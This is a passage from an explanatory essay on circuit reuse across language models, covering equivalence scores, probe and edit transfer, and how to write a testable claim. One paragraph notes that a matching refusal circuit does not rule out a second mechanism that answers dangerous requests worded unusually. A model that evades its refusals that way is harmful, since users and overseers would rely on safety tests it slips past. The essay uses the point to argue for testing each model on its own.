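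Sun and Toneva write that the level of detail in the comparison "depends wholly on the interventions being performed" to generate variants. If a researcher counted a trained network with a different internal procedure as a variant, the score would compare the models at a coarser level. The result therefore applies to a level of description that the researcher has chosen, although the final score does not specify that level.

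The distance measure is another choice. Sun and Toneva use linear maps because language models seem to represent much information linearly, and they note that more complex measures are possible. With 200 sentences and layers hundreds of units wide, an unrestricted linear map could usually convert one model's values into another's without error, for the reason that Kornblith and colleagues' theorem gives. The distances are informative only if researchers restrict the map or test it on sentences they did not use to fit it. Researchers must also decide how high a score has to be to count as the same. With most cutoffs, 0.92 counts as the same and 0.13 as different, but the 0.43 among the sorting procedures could count as either.

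### Other architectures and larger systems

All the language models in these studies are Transformers. Mamba, a rival design, has no attention heads of this kind. It processes text in order, updating an internal state of fixed size, so researchers can't find a previous-token head in it by measuring attention the way Trott did. Anyone who claims that Mamba and a Transformer share a circuit has to define the circuit's parts by their effects, for example as "a part that carries information from one token to the next position". Researchers could then intervene on that information in both models and compare the results.

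Attention patterns can also mislead even when every model has attention heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares circuits across architectures in models with about a billion parameters. Its title refers to the difference between a head's preferred pattern and its causal role in a task. Congruity doesn't rely on attention patterns, because it needs only internal values and a way to alter unimportant parts. It could in principle compare Mamba with a Transformer, but Sun and Toneva's experiments cover only Transformers.

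The models are also far from current frontier systems. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits has 2.8 billion parameters. Developers seldom publish the sizes of leading systems, so outsiders can't calculate how many times larger they are. After a leading model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, but Tigges and colleagues studied only the initial training.

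The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can learn, such as matching verbs to subjects and choosing a year later than a given one. Beyond a certain size, larger models did little better on them. The team warns that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. If so, a shared algorithm for completing names would be weak evidence that models of different sizes also share one for writing software or planning a long task.

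### What each use requires

People make reuse claims for different purposes, and some purposes need much more similarity than others:

| Use | What the models must share | What to check in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a large model through a small one | The same steps in the same order, at the level of detail of the explanation | Whether later steps respond as the explanation predicts when someone replaces the output of an earlier one |
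| Transferring a probe | The same information in the same directions, or a known map between them | The probe's accuracy on new examples |
| Transferring an edit | Corresponding parts with the same effects, and no other route that restores the behaviour | Both the intended change and any side effects |
| Predicting failures on new inputs | The same responses to those inputs, including the same mistakes | Whether both models fail on the same examples |
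| Citing a finding as safety evidence | The same mechanism on every input that matters, and no second mechanism that produces the harmful behaviour | The original safety test, repeated on inputs chosen to make it fail |

Sun and Toneva mainly want to use equivalence to explain large models through small ones, so that researchers can reuse results instead of starting afresh with every model. They argue that because Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on name completion, it is enough to interpret the smaller one. This is reasonable if we only want to know that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other. But the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, so someone who studied only that model would miss a kind of head that the larger one uses.

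A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal values. A probe trained on one model can fail on a second model that encodes the same information along different directions, even if both models follow the same steps. Researchers could first fit a map between the two models, but they would then have to check that the map does not supply the answer by itself.

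Merullo and colleagues successfully edited one model using a circuit found in another. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly. Judging from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, inhibition heads could direct the copying heads away from wrong answers, but in this task the inhibition heads attended to right and wrong colours alike. When the team made three inhibition heads and the negative head attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads then attended less to wrong colours, as expected from the circuit.

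The team transferred only the idea for the edit. It first had to find the corresponding heads in GPT-2 medium, and anyone working with another model would have to do the same. The edit also requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it tests an explanation but could not serve as a practical repair. Further training can make such an edit out of date, because a head can lose its role, as the name mover in Pythia-160M did.

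Knowing that two models share an algorithm doesn't help much in predicting their failures. One copying head in GPT-2 medium responds too strongly to the word "brown", which causes a large share of the model's mistakes on Colored Objects. The general procedure of detecting, selecting and copying doesn't predict this error, because another model could follow it and have trouble with a different colour or none. To predict such mistakes, researchers need to compare the models' responses to individual inputs.

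A claim of circuit reuse has to establish the most when it is used as safety evidence, because safety usually concerns what a model will not do. Suppose researchers find a circuit that makes one model refuse dangerous requests, then find a matching circuit in another. The second model may have another circuit that answers the same requests when they are worded unusually. Finding the refusal circuit does not rule this out, however close the match is. Researchers can use the match to decide where to look and which interventions to try, but the second model still needs its own safety tests.

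Trott argues that reuse claims would still matter if automated tools could soon find the circuits in every new model, because people would need a theory of how models are alike to make sense of the results. This argument is convincing for research, where the aim is to understand many models together. It is less convincing for safety testing, where examining the model itself is better than relying on a comparison when both are possible.

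### A claim that someone can test

The claim "Pythia-2.8B uses the same name-completion circuit as Pythia-160M" leaves out most of the details that a test requires. A more useful version might be:

> Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B both contain copying heads, which raise the probability of the name they attend to most, and earlier steering heads, which direct the copying heads away from a repeated name. The test uses 1,000 new sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Replacing the steering heads' outputs with their outputs from a sentence that repeats the other name makes the copying heads switch their attention from one name to the other in at least 80% of the sentences in each model. Replacing the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen earlier heads does so in less than 10%.

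The percentages are only examples, but researchers should fix them before running the test, choose the heads using sentences that aren't in the test, and apply the same rules to both models. The claim is false if either model lacks one of the groups or misses either percentage.

The test measures the copying heads' attention because the model's final answer would be misleading. In the Pythia models, the copy-suppression heads don't use the signal from the inhibition heads. They would keep lowering the score of the name repeated in the original sentence, so the answer might stay the same even if the copying heads had switched their attention.

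The claim does not cover how the steering heads receive the information that a name has occurred twice, so it can be true even though Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads. Tigges and colleagues' results already count against a stronger version, which would require the models to detect the repetition with the same kinds of head.
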